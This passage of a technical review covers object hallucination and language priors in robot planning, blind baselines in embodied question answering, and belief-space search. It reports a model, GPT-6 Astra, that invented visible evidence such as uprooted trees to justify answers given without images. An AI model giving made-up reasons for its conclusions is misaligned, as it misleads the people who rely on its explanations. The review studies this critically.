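An empty gripper moving across a table may do little damage. It is worse when the gripper is holding something and the destination is missing. A robot that has picked up the knives and releases them where it expects a dishwasher rack will drop them on the floor. Lee and colleagues' definition of place hallucination does not cover this case, because it requires the gripper to be empty.

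### Evidence of physical harm

The closest case to real harm comes from *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), in which language models steered a small wheeled robot with no arm around a building to deliver butter. The models often failed to distinguish stairs from ramps. When one tried to move closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn the researchers, it drove the robot off the edge. Earlier, models had tried to take the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. These errors were misjudgments of a place and of what the robot could do there, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucinated objects.

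In another *Butter-Bench* task, the robot had to go to a user's marked location, notice that the user had moved, and ask where they were. None of the six models did so in any of its five attempts, while the people who steered the robot remotely always did. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now about a year old or more.

Benchmarks of safe household planning mostly study real objects that a planner overlooks. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses simulated tasks from the benchmark *IS-Bench* (2025), such as pouring water in a scene with a power strip or cooking tofu in one with a blanket. An attempt counts as a safe success only if the robot meets both the task goal and a separate safety goal. *CAPSafe* (2026) found that models good at spotting hazards in single actions did not necessarily produce safe long plans. *Vision-Language-Action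 Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result from a simulated test suite, in which many agents perceived hazards but failed to plan around them.

Substituting one object for another could create some of the same hazards. *MADRA* (2025) lists microwaving metal among its household fire risks, and a planner that cannot find a ceramic bowl might use a steel one instead. This link is plausible, but these benchmarks do not measure it. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) warns that minor perception errors in a home can cause catastrophic damage or injury, but it takes this claim from earlier work.

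A simulated example in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) shows a trade-off between safety and completing the task. The robot had to fetch a houseplant that stood beside a book. Under one control method, it ended up holding the book, with a safety cost of 19 (lower is better). Under another, it fetched the plant at a cost of 12. Under a third, it ended with nothing in its gripper at a cost of 3. In this single case, scoring the robot on safety alone would favor the method that fetched nothing.

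### What feedback can detect

Execution feedback is what a robot learns from the results of its actions, such as an error message, a sensor reading or a new image. It works well when the failure changes something the robot measures. A gripper that closes completely holds nothing, so a finger-position sensor can reveal an empty grasp. The same sensor would not reveal the ketchup in Vo and colleagues' experiment, because the gripper held a real bottle. A camera could show the difference, unless the perception module labels the bottle as mustard.

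The robot also needs a record of what should now be true. *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA* (2026) points out that VLAs usually keep the state of objects implicit in their internal features, where separate checking software cannot easily inspect it. Its system keeps explicit records of the target and destination, updates them as the robot moves, and uses them for geometric checks. A planner that writes out its steps already has something to check, but it must also act on the result of the check. CAPEAM kept trying to use the occupied microwave even though its attempts had no effect.

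Sometimes the robot needs feedback from a person. In another *Butter-Bench* task, it had to wait until the user confirmed that they had taken the butter. Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before the user could reply. The six models waited properly in 10% of attempts on average, compared with 67% for the human operators.

Feedback also arrives only after the robot has acted, and it usually concerns the step, not the original request. In the shower example, a camera could confirm that the step succeeded, but to catch the error, the robot would have to compare the result with what the person asked for.

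## Can a model answer questions about a home without seeing it?

A camera can correct a robot's mistake only if the model uses the picture. One way to test whether it does is embodied question answering (EQA), in which a robot explores a building to answer a question about it. For example, a robot asked "What color is the car?" starts at a random spot in a simulated house, finds the car and replies. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) defines each test item as {Q, E, Y}, where Q is the question, E the environment and Y the correct answer in that environment.

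A blind baseline is a model that receives the question but no information from the home. It can often answer correctly because many questions have one likely answer. Its score is how much a model can get right without sight. If a model with a camera scores 64% and a blind one scores 49%, the images add 15 points. The overall scores don't show whether the sighted model got the other 49 points from the images or by guessing.

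### Early tests in simulated houses

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tests blind methods, which get the question but no images, on the first EQA dataset of 8,985 questions about simulated houses. The questions come from templates that ask which room an object is in, what colour it is, or what is next to it. One simple blind method found the same question in the training set, or the one that shared the most words with it, and gave the most common answer to that question.

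The lookup table scored 48.5%. Always giving the most common answer in the dataset scored 17.2%. The best robot agent at the time, which navigated the house and looked, scored 53.6% when it started 10 steps from the object. When it started 50 steps away, it scored 44.3%, which is lower than the lookup table.

The table worked because the questions repeated and the answers were skewed. Only 6 of the 933 test questions were missing from the training set, and brown, grey and black made up nearly 60% of all the answers. The dataset's makers had tried to prevent such skew by removing questions whose answers had a normalised entropy below 0.5. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread, and it is usually normalised by dividing by the highest value possible for that number of answers, so that 1 is a perfectly even spread. On that definition, a question with two possible answers split 88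 to 12 has a normalised entropy of about 0.53, so it would pass the filter even though a blind model could get it right 88% of the time.

Another blind method, a simple classifier that averaged the words of the question, correctly answered about 53% of the colour questions and 52% of the room questions, but only 9% of the questions about what was next to, above or below an object. Those questions had more varied answers, but they also made up only 2.4% of the training set, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

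A robot agent can also fail because it never reaches the object. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, removed this problem by giving the sighted model the last five images along the ideal route. They then trained the same network with either the images or the question replaced by zeros. In houses that the models had not seen in training, the results were:

| Input | Correct answers (%) |
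|---|---|
| Question and images | 64.0 |
| Question only | 48.8 |
| Images only | 44.2 |
| None (most common answer) | 19.8 |

For a typical question, one answer was correct about half the time. For example, half the bathtubs were grey. The images-only model did not receive the question, but it could detect a prominent colour or recognise the room, which narrowed down the likely answers.

Thomason and colleagues also tested IQUAD, a dataset with randomised object locations. The question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as always giving the most common answer, while the full model scored 88.3% in unfamiliar rooms. A dataset's design can therefore remove most of the benefit of guessing from the question alone. The result is weaker evidence about the value of camera images, because the full model received a map with the true location of every object.

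These blind models were trained on the benchmark's questions, so they had learned that bathtubs in its particular collection of simulated houses were often grey. The kind of language prior that puts a dishwasher into a plan comes from general text. Testing that prior requires a blind model that has not been trained on the benchmark's answers.

### Following directions without looking

Robots that follow written directions showed a similar pattern. *Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) used Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent moves through panoramic photographs of real buildings. The instructions might tell it to take a hallway, enter a bedroom and stop by the mirror. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal.

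Hu and colleagues trained two leading models, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring, with and without visual features. In unfamiliar buildings, Speaker-Follower succeeded 35.2% of the time without visual features and 29.0% with them. Self-Monitoring succeeded 39.7% of the time without them and 40.5% with them. In buildings from the training set, however, visual features raised Self-Monitoring's success rate from 36.1% to 62.8%. The training set had only 61 environments, and the researchers suggest that the models learned what particular staircases looked like instead of learning to recognise staircases in general.

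The blind agents still had useful information about the building, because the benchmark lets an agent stand only at fixed points and move only to neighbouring ones. If an instruction says to turn left at the couch and there is only one left turn, the agent can take it without seeing the couch. It would presumably make the same turn if the couch were missing, and the benchmark would count that as a success.

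The training method also affects how much vision helps. Thomason and colleagues tested agents in unfamiliar buildings. When training kept the agents on the correct route, the blind agent scored 22.1% and the sighted one 19.6%. When the agents followed their own choices during training, including wrong turns, the sighted agent scored 21.8% and the blind one 13.9%. Hu and colleagues tried both methods, and the blind version of Speaker-Follower scored higher than the sighted version with each.

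### Questions written by people

By 2024, researchers could test large language models that already had general expectations about homes. Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEQA*, collected 1,636 questions from people who had watched recorded tours of real homes, offices and other indoor spaces. The questions cover seven types:

- recognising objects
- recognising attributes such as colour
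- recognising states, such as whether a door is open
- locating objects
- spatial reasoning
- working out what objects can be used for
- outside knowledge

Some answers are easy to guess. A blind model that says the microwave door is not propped open will usually be right, and it was right in this case. Other answers are nearly impossible to guess, such as the bicycle to the left of the kitchen pass-through.

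Since the answers are free text, another language model grades each one from 1 to 5. The benchmark converts each grade σ into a percentage, (σ − 1)/4 × 100, and averages the results, so an answer graded 3 counts as 50%. A blind model's score is therefore not simply the share of questions it answered correctly. If asked where the toaster is, it might say "on the kitchen counter" and get partial credit even if the reference answer is more specific.

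GPT-4V, the strongest of the sighted models, scored 49.6% when given 50 images from each tour, while people scored 86.8%. Sight helped most with recognising and locating objects and with recognising attributes, according to Majumdar and colleagues. For most other types, the sighted models came closer to blind GPT-4, and on spatial questions they were often no better. In a separate test on 557 of the questions, the agent had to explore for itself, and GPT-4V scored 41.8% against 35.5% for blind GPT-4. (Shelton and colleagues print these two scores the other way round, apparently by mistake. A public leaderboard, Wizwand's *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA v1 (test)*, lists 35.5% for the blind model.)

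These results are dated, since GPT-4V is several generations old, but they were not unusual for their time. Singh, Pavlakos and Stamoulis (2024), in *Evaluating Zero-Shot GPT-4V Performance on 3D Visual*, also found blind models surprisingly strong on older question sets with a fixed list of answers.

A small gap between blind and sighted scores can also mean that the robot never found the right view. *CityEQA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this outdoors in a simulated city, again with grades from 1 to 5. Blind GPT-4 averaged 1.90 and blind Qwen-2.5 averaged 2.34. An agent that had to explore the city without using landmarks averaged 2.31, so it seemed to gain little from its camera. But GPT-4o averaged 4.37 when the researchers gave it an image taken from the right spot, so the difficulty lay mostly in getting a good image.

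### Blind tests of newer models

Blind scores have been much lower on some recent benchmarks. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and videos. The questions are about things that a picture implies but does not show directly, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the models at 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. It scored 6.6% without the images and videos.

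That figure probably understates how well Astra could score by guessing. The blind run used a separate system prompt, with an instruction not to guess if Astra lacked the information to answer. It would be fairer to ask for a best guess every time, as Shelton and colleagues did in their blind test. Even so, the low score is good evidence that few of these questions can be answered from their wording alone. Astra answered 67 of the 522 questions correctly at least once in three blind attempts, but only four correctly all three times.

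Astra invented evidence for some of the answers it gave without seeing the image. Asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, it replied that the director was too far away. This was correct, but Astra had no picture to judge the distance from. Another question mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel and asked for the cause. Astra correctly suggested a flood or mudflow, but described exposed roots and uprooted trees as visible proof. A grader that checks only the conclusion would miss the invented evidence, and a household robot that did the same thing could give a false reason for its plan.

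*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models without visual input on questions about planning physical tasks. Its benchmark has 1,200 questions based on videos of people and robots at work, many of them in kitchens and factories. Half are four-option multiple-choice questions about what must be true before an action or what will change after it. On these, two text-only models and three models with their visual input removed averaged between 22% and 26% accuracy, when random choice would give 25%.

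Without images, the models still earned some credit on the open-ended questions, which can ask how to recover from a failed step. On the group of questions that includes recovery, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.9% without images and 38.6% with them. The scoring rules may give some credit for general knowledge about how to recover from a spill or a dropped tool. Across the whole benchmark, removing images lowered the three models' scores by 17 to 22 points.

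A model can score near chance without the images and still do poorly with them. On the four-choice questions, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 38% with the images, and GPT-6 Astra, which Lu and colleagues did not test blind, averaged 43%.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) break down results by question type in *SAW-Bench*. They recorded 786 videos with smart glasses and wrote 2,071 multiple-choice questions about where the wearer was, how they had moved and what they could do. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-5.2 answered correctly with and without the video.

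| Question type | Random choice | Blind | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the wearer is | 34.0 | 38.0 | 45.5 |
| Direction relative to the start or end | 25.9 | 23.0 | 25.8 |
| Shape of the route | 21.4 | 36.6 | 50.6 |
| How to get back to the start | 27.5 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| What changed in the scene | 28.0 | 38.0 | 63.0 |
| Whether an action is possible | 56.2 | 54.3 | 63.0 |
| All questions | 27.5 | 31.3 | 41.0 |

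The video added about 10 points overall, but the gain varied widely by question type. It added 25 points on questions about what had changed in the scene and almost nothing on questions about relative direction, which make up 40% of the total and so pull the average down. GPT-5.2 was at chance on the direction questions with or without the video, which suggests that it could not work out direction from what it saw. A habit of guessing from the text would not explain this, because those guesses were no better than chance.

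Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write a caption for each video and then answer from the caption alone. It scored 31.3%, the same as with no information about the video. Planners that receive a written description of a room instead of an image could have the same problem. A single caption holds less information than a detailed list of objects and positions, but any description can leave out a fact that the plan depends on.

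The newer blind scores can't be compared directly with OpenEQA's or read as a trend, because the questions, answer formats and scoring all differ. Some newer benchmarks also use questions deliberately chosen to resist guessing. Low blind scores show that those benchmarks test sight better, but the newer models may still rely on expectations as much as older ones when a question allows it.

### Why equal scores can mislead

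When OpenEQA came out, its researchers concluded that models given images were relying on knowledge from text to answer spatial questions. The article *Meta's OpenEQA Benchmark for Embodied AI Finds Current Vision and Language Models* quotes them as calling even the best models nearly "blind" on such questions. The scores show that the images brought little overall benefit, but they don't establish that the models ignored the images, because a model that uses the images and makes mistakes can score the same as one that guesses.

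Suppose that researchers ask "Is there a dishwasher?" in 100 kitchens, 80 of which have one. A blind model that always says yes scores 80%. Now take two sighted models:

- Model A ignores the image and always says yes. It is right in all 80 kitchens with a dishwasher and wrong in all 20 without, so it scores 80%.
- Model B relies entirely on the image but misreads one kitchen in five of each kind. It is right in 64 of the 80 kitchens with a dishwasher and 16 of the 20 without, so it also scores 80%.

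All three scores are identical, but the two models that receive images would behave very differently in a robot. In a kitchen with no dishwasher, Model A would always plan to use one, while Model B would usually detect that it was missing.

Hu and colleagues found that the blind and sighted versions of the navigation agent Self-Monitoring had similar success rates in unfamiliar buildings, but the sighted agent often succeeded on instructions where the blind one failed. Averaging the two agents' predictions at each step raised success to 46.9%, compared with 43.5% for two sighted agents combined and 41.0% for two blind ones. The sighted agent was therefore getting something from the images that its average score did not reflect.

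Comparing the sighted and blind models' answers question by question is more informative than comparing their total scores. If the sighted model repeats the blind model's mistakes, it is probably relying on the same expectations. Rohrbach and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared captioning errors with a text-only model's predictions. Agreement on correct answers is little evidence of this, since a model can get them right by either looking or guessing.

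### Asking the same question in two scenes

A more direct test keeps the question the same but changes the scene so that the correct answer changes. In the dishwasher example, researchers could make a second version of each kitchen, removing the dishwasher if there is one and adding one if there isn't. Model A would still always answer yes, so it would be right in only one version of each kitchen and its score would fall to 50%. Model B would still score 80% if it were as accurate on the altered kitchens as on the originals.

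Shelton and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle, PQB-EQA, in the video game Minecraft. It pairs each question with two environments that have different correct answers. For example, the answer to whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest is yes in one environment and no in the other. The model chooses between the two answers, so a model with no visual input should score 50% on average.

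Balancing the answers over a whole dataset does not ensure that a model needs to see the home. In an extreme example from the researchers, every environment in a dataset contains dogs and none contains cats. If half the questions ask about dogs and half about cats, yes and no will be equally common, but a model can still get every answer right from the question alone. In IQUAD, which the researchers consider the closest earlier dataset to theirs, true and false were equally likely for only 5 of 128 questions.

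Without screenshots, GPT-4o scored 50.7% on PQB-EQA's 424 items, which is not significantly different from chance. It scored 82.7% with them. The gap was large on both yes-or-no questions and the other questions, so the model was using the images.

The screenshots came from people who had already explored each environment to find the answer, so the result shows that GPT-4o could use good evidence, but not that it could find that evidence itself. People took about 279 actions per question on average, and a robot that stopped too early might guess. Minecraft's blocky scenes also look very different from a real kitchen, and a model choosing between two answers could not name an object of its own.

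The 82.7% score counts each item separately. A stricter score would give credit only when the model answers the same question correctly in both environments. Model A would then score zero, and a model that guessed at random would score 25%. GPT-4o would score between about 65% (if its errors were all on different questions) and 83% (if its errors were on both versions of the same questions).

When testing a household robot, the two scenes should differ as little as possible. Shelton and colleagues match whole environments, which may differ in many ways besides the answer. If a researcher removes only the dishwasher, a changed answer must come from the missing appliance or from traces of the edit. The cupboards, sink and dirty plates would still suggest a dishwasher, so what the robot sees would conflict with what it expects.

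Some experiments on planning and control come close to this. Chakraborty and colleagues removed needed objects from a written scene list, and *LIBERO-PRO* removed the salad dressing from the table while keeping the instruction. A version for camera-based planners would give the same instruction in both kitchens and compare the plans. "Clean up after dinner" would work well because the robot can do it with or without a dishwasher. "Put the knives in the dishwasher" becomes impossible in the second kitchen, so it also tests whether the planner will decline. The test would also need kitchens with unusual layouts, or a model could score well by learning where the simulator normally puts things.

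## Do simulated homes reward guessing from typical layouts?

Researchers usually test object searches in simulated homes. If nearly every object in the simulator is in its usual room, the test rewards a robot for trying the most likely room first but doesn't show what the robot would do if the object were elsewhere or missing.

### How simulated homes get their furniture

Some simulated homes, including those in the large collections HM3D and Matterport3D, are 3D scans of real buildings, with the furniture where people left it. *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (Scicluna, Paul and Alempijevic, 2026) uses an HM3D test with 2,000 searches in 20 scenes. The test has only six kinds of target: chairs, beds, potted plants, toilets, televisions and couches. Beds and toilets are seldom outside bedrooms and bathrooms, so a robot that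 heads for the right kind of room is already close to succeeding.

Designers can also build the rooms by hand, as in AI2-THOR, a simulator with kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. ALFRED is a set of household tasks in these rooms. A model can learn the designers' habits. *From Reactive to Map-Based AI* (2026) describes a robot that uses a Llama 2 model, trained further on AI2-THOR, to recognise areas of a home from their objects and skip unlikely areas. It travelled 30% less than a robot using the original model, which often misidentified areas, partly because it had not been trained on how AI2-THOR arranges objects.

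Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026), in *RoboAgent*, trained a planner on ALFRED tasks. They taught it where to look for things by using the simulator's record of object locations as the correct answers. On a separate test built from ALFRED, the planner succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 56.3% for GPT-4o. On a test in another simulator, Habitat, it succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for GPT-4o. The Habitat test also has different objects, actions and types of task, so unfamiliar layouts are only one possible reason for the drop.

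*ProcTHOR* (2022) generates whole houses automatically by sampling a floor plan, connecting the rooms and then placing objects on floors, walls and surfaces. Placement rules can build typical layouts into these houses. If the rules put toasters only on kitchen counters, a model that expects toasters there will always be right. A generator could instead scatter objects to make guessing useless, as the question-answering dataset IQUAD does.

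### How a language model steers the search

Shah, Equi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation with Large Language Models*, describe a method called Language Frontier Guide (LFG). If the target is a dishwasher, it works like this:

1. The robot maps what it has seen, labels the objects and marks the frontiers, which are the edges between explored and unexplored space.
2. It groups nearby objects into clusters, such as "sink, oven" or "bed, lamp", and lists them for a language model (GPT-3.5 in the experiments).
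3. It asks the model ten times which cluster is most likely to lead to a dishwasher, and ten times which is least likely. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer.
4. It scores each frontier by its distance and, if there is a cluster within two metres, by that cluster's votes.
5. It drives to the frontier with the highest score and repeats the process. If its detector reports a dishwasher, it goes straight there.

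With the weights that Shah and colleagues chose, the score is h = 300P − 150N − d, where P is the share of "most likely" votes, N is the share of "least likely" votes and d is the distance. Suppose a frontier by the sink is 60 distance units away and gets seven of the ten "most likely" votes and no "least likely" ones, so it scores 210 − 0 − 60 = 150. A frontier by the bed is only 20 units away, but it gets one "most likely" vote and eight "least likely" ones, so it scores 30 − 120 − 20 = −110. The robot goes to the sink, whereas without the votes it would have gone to the bed because it is closer.

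The formula doesn't account for homes without a dishwasher. The votes only rank the frontiers against each other, so one always ranks highest.

### What the prior adds to the score

Shah and colleagues tested LFG in HM3D with the language model's scores and again with random ones. The table also includes a robot that always goes to the nearest frontier and an earlier system that follows the language model's choice directly. SPL (success weighted by path length) gives a successful search full credit only if the robot took the shortest route.

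| Method | Success (%) | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| LFG | 68.9 | 0.36 |
| LFG with random scores | 61.1 | not reported |
| Nearest frontier | 61.1 | 0.34 |
| Language model's choice followed directly | 54.4 | 0.27 |

The prior added 7.8 percentage points, but the robot found most targets without it. Following the model directly did worse than ignoring it. LFG probably did better because it also weighs distance, so it falls back on ordinary exploration when the votes are evenly split. The simulated robots received the true label of every object they saw, because object detectors work poorly on the simulator's images. So the results don't show how well the prior works when the robot mislabels objects.

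In AI2-THOR, the robot with the specially trained Llama 2 model had an SPL of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for nearest-frontier search. This gain is much larger than LFG's, as one would expect if the model had learned the simulator's layouts, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

Scicluna and colleagues use a simpler prior. Their software compares each object's name with nine room names and converts the similarities into probabilities. It then estimates how likely an object o and the target t are to share a room:

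score(o, t) = Σᵣ pₒ(r) × pₜ(r)

If a sink has a probability of 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.4 for the bathroom, and a microwave has 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the dining room, their score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The method found 53.9% of targets in HM3D, compared with 52.3% for an earlier method that also uses a prior. This result was competitive even though the prior was rough. When the researchers checked the scores against the scanned homes, the five highest-scoring objects for each target included, on average, only about half of the five that most often shared its room.

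### Every target exists

Three common test design choices can hide a planner's reliance on typical layouts: including only targets that exist, putting objects where people expect them, and giving the planner the true list of objects.

In the HM3D test, a search succeeds only if the robot gets within a metre of the target in fewer than 500 steps, so there has to be a target to find. The test therefore doesn't penalize a robot for never considering that the object might be missing.

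*Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that builds benchmarks automatically. The software produced 220 household tasks in AI2-THOR and checks that every instruction is feasible. This sensibly guards against broken tasks, but it also excludes every request for an absent object. GPT-5.5 completed 83% of the tasks, but that score doesn't measure how it would handle an impossible one. The software also checks its question-answering benchmarks for questions that a model can answer without the images, but it has no equivalent check for the household tasks. *VLN-NF* departs from the usual practice of including only feasible tasks by replacing real targets with absent ones.

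### Objects sit where people expect them

Suppose a robot has time to search two of a home's four rooms for a microwave, and it always searches the kitchen and then the living room. The microwave is in the kitchen in typical homes and in a bedroom in atypical ones. A second robot also starts with the kitchen but changes its route when it sees clues such as a kettle on a bedroom shelf. The clues sometimes mislead it, so it finds the microwave in 90% of typical homes and 70% of atypical ones.

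| Robot | 90 typical and 10 atypical homes | 50 typical and 50 atypical homes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 90 found | 50 found |
| Follows clues | 88 found | 80 found |
| Two random rooms | 50 found | 50 found |

On the first set of homes, the fixed-order robot scores slightly higher than the one that follows clues. On the even split, it does no better than picking rooms at random. Only the mix of homes differs between the two tests. If real homes are 90% typical, the first set better predicts average performance, but the average doesn't show that the fixed-order robot fails in every atypical home. Reporting results for typical and atypical homes separately would show this.

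*ECHO* (2026), a dataset about where people carry household objects, allows such a breakdown. It uses scanned homes to estimate where each object usually belongs, and deliberately varies how closely the destinations match those estimates. About 36% of the destinations are typical, 30% plausible and 24% atypical, and the other 10% fall outside the estimated patterns.

### The planner receives the true object list

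*LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as planners in two simulators. The planner can only choose steps from a list of skills, such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge". For VirtualHome, the benchmark has a separate list for each home, averaging about 352 skills, so a planner can't choose "open the dishwasher" if the home doesn't have one. For AI2-THOR, it uses a single list of 214 skills, so a planner can still choose an object that is missing from a particular room.

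They also assumed that the robot knows where every object is. Even so, GPT-3 failed 162 of the ALFRED tasks. In 21 of these failures (13.0%), the plan did not fit what was visible or accessible, such as trying to grab an object inside a closed drawer. In another 51, the planner chose the wrong object, such as a pan instead of a pot. The researchers' failure categories do not include invented objects, which the fixed skill lists largely prevent.

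Xu and colleagues' results suggest how much this kind of help can matter. They also tested their planner in ALFWorld, a version of the ALFRED tasks that provides either images or a written description of the visible objects. The planner succeeded in 77.6% of tasks with images, compared with 92.1% in familiar homes and 94.0% in unfamiliar ones with text. GPT-4o scored 24.0% with images and 78.6% to 83.6% with text, although its figures come from earlier papers that may have used different set-ups.

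The text gives the correct name of every visible object, so the planner cannot mistake an oven for a dishwasher. It also includes the result of the last action, which may explain some of the gap. But it describes only what is in view, so the planner still has to search.

### The case for using the prior

Real homes are regular too, so a robot has good reason to expect a dishwasher near the sink. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (Miura, 2026) measured how much such regularities help within a single room. It used real room layouts to estimate where each object was likely to be, then calculated how much of a room a search guided by those estimates would cover before finding the target. This search covered less of the room than one that treated every position as equally likely.

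Layouts generated by two open language models helped too, but the reduction was only 10% to 32% as large. Smoothing the estimates from both sources raised this to 29% to 58%. The models predicted which objects a type of room contains better than where in the room those objects stand. This supports using a language model to choose the kitchen, but gives less reason to trust its prediction of which wall the dishwasher is on.

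Other studies suggest that predictable objects are easier to find. In *3DGSNav* (2026), most of the model's reasoning failures involved objects that can stand almost anywhere, such as plants, and almost none involved beds, toilets or televisions. But predictability is only part of the explanation. *RTNav* (2026) reports that its robot found chairs fairly reliably, although they appear in many kinds of room, while televisions were among the harder targets. A home usually has several chairs, and finding any one counts as a success.

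The evidence from unusual buildings is weaker. *EvolveNav* (2026) attributes its method's improvement on Matterport3D to the failure of fixed priors in "geometrically complex or unusual" places. A complicated floor plan can make a search harder even if every object is in its usual room, so the improvement does not show how much unusual placement matters.

### Sixty-six searches in a real building

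*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) tested Scicluna and colleagues' method on a university research floor. Spot, a four-legged robot, searched for 11 kinds of object six times each and succeeded in 30 of the 66 trials (45.5%), compared with 53.9% in the simulated homes.

The robot found the fridge in five of six searches. In one of them, it first favoured a hallway leading to the kitchen, switched to the laboratory as the scores changed, then turned back towards the kitchen and found the fridge. It never found the whiteboard marker. In one of those searches, none of the objects it saw were clearly associated with any room, so the scores were nearly equal everywhere and the robot kept crossing the same junction between distant hallways until time ran out.

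Those two objects fit the idea that the prior helps when an object belongs to a particular room, but the microwave does not. The prior should favor the kitchen for a microwave just as it does for a fridge, yet the robot failed to find the microwave in all six trials. In two of them, it stopped at something else it had labelled a microwave. Detection was probably a bigger problem than the prior. Across all targets, the robot succeeded in 75% of searches for large objects but fewer than 30% of searches for medium or small ones.

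The lower overall success rate is weak evidence that the prior transfers badly to real buildings. With only 66 trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 34% to 57%, which includes the simulated result. Seven failures happened because the robot entered an off-limits area or tried to walk through glass. Without those trials, its success rate was 50.8%. The camera's useful range was also 3 metres, instead of 5 in the simulator, and the researchers changed the targets and the detector's confidence thresholds.

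They also replaced the list of household rooms with one written for the building, including "printing station" and "elevator room", so the robot's prior was partly tailored to the test. Even so, about half of the accessible space was a laboratory full of chairs and tables, which are poor clues to what else is nearby.

Chua and colleagues did not run the robot without its prior. To measure how much the prior helped or hurt, they would need to repeat the searches on the same floor with random scores, as Shah and colleagues did in simulation. They would then need to move the fridge into the laboratory and run both versions again.

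## When may a robot assume what is in a closed container or an unseen room?

A robot should treat its guess about what is in a closed container as a probability and plan to look. A robot sent to fetch milk, for example, usually can't see any when it sets off, because the fridge door is closed. If it assumes nothing about what is behind the door, it has no reason to try the fridge before the oven. But if it treats "the milk is in the fridge" as a fact, its plan to take the milk out fails whenever somebody has finished the carton. The guess only has to be good enough to choose where to look first, because the robot can leave the steps that need the milk until it has found some.

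### Starting with an empty list

Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues (2021), in *Online Grounding of Symbolic Planning Domains in Unknown Environments*, describe a planner called OGAMUS that assumes almost nothing. It starts with an empty list of objects, and its goals name only kinds of object, such as getting an apple into a box. The planner can't find a plan for that goal until the list contains at least one apple and one box. Until then, the robot moves to random spots that appear free of obstacles and lists whatever its object detector reports along the way.

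OGAMUS therefore can't include a dishwasher in a plan unless its detector has reported one. The detector was often wrong, and in simulated rooms 58% to 72% of the entries on the list matched no real object, depending on the task. The robot still succeeded in 78% of searches for an object and 75% of attempts to open one, partly because many false entries had nothing to do with the goal. When it had to put one object on another, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 80% when the simulator supplied the true objects.

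In a separate test in simulated apartments, OGAMUS found 56.8% of its targets, compared with 36.6% for the winner of a recent navigation challenge, which had learned by trial and error. But OGAMUS knew its exact position, an advantage the challenge did not allow.

The robot explores only by moving and turning. Milk in a closed fridge would never get onto its list of objects, so the planner would never have a reason to open the fridge. The planner needs some expectation about what the fridge might contain.

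### Holding the guess as a probability

In belief-space planning, the robot keeps a belief, which is a set of possible states of the world with a probability for each. The planner chooses actions for their effect on this belief as well as on the world. Opening the fridge doesn't move the milk to the table, but it can be the best step because the robot will learn whether the milk is inside.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the milk is in the fridge, 0.1 that it is on the counter, and 0.3 that it is elsewhere or that there isn't any. If the milk is in the fridge, opening the door reveals it 90% of the time, and something hides it the other 10%. The robot opens the fridge and sees no milk. To update its belief, it multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing no milk in that case, then divides each product by their sum, 0.46.

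| Where the milk is | Before | Chance of seeing none in the fridge | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Counter | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Elsewhere or absent | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The fridge has gone from the best guess to a poor one, although the robot hasn't ruled it out.

When a robot looks in the fridge and doesn't find the milk, the probability that the milk is there falls by an amount that depends on how much of the fridge the robot saw. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, calculate the chance of missing an object that is there as (1 − v) + v × p, where v is the share of the place that the camera can see and p is the chance of overlooking an object in plain view, which they set at 0.01. A robot that sees 91% of the shelves would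 miss the milk about 10% of the time, as in the example. A robot that sees only half of them would miss it about half the time, and after a failed look the probability that the milk is in the fridge would still be 0.43. The robot should then move a few jars to see more of the shelves before it searches anywhere else.

### Choosing where to look next

The robot can't drive to "elsewhere or absent", so it has to divide that 0.3. Suppose it gives 0.12 to the dining table and 0.18 to everything else, including the possibility that there is no milk. After the failed look, these become 0.26 and 0.39. The dining table is now more likely than the counter (0.22), but it is 8 metres from the fridge and 7 metres from the counter, while the counter is 2 metres from the fridge.

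Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection*, give a rule for such choices. The expected cost of searching a place is

Q = D + R + (1 − P) × Q′

where D is the distance to the place, R is the cost of searching it, P is the chance of finding the object there, and Q′ is the expected cost of carrying on from there if the search fails. To keep the sums short, assume that looking at the counter or the table costs nothing and always reveals milk that is there, and leave out a second look in the fridge.

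- Counter, then table: 2 + (1 − 0.22) × 7 ≈ 7.5 metres
- Table, then counter: 8 + (1 − 0.26) × 7 ≈ 13.2 metres

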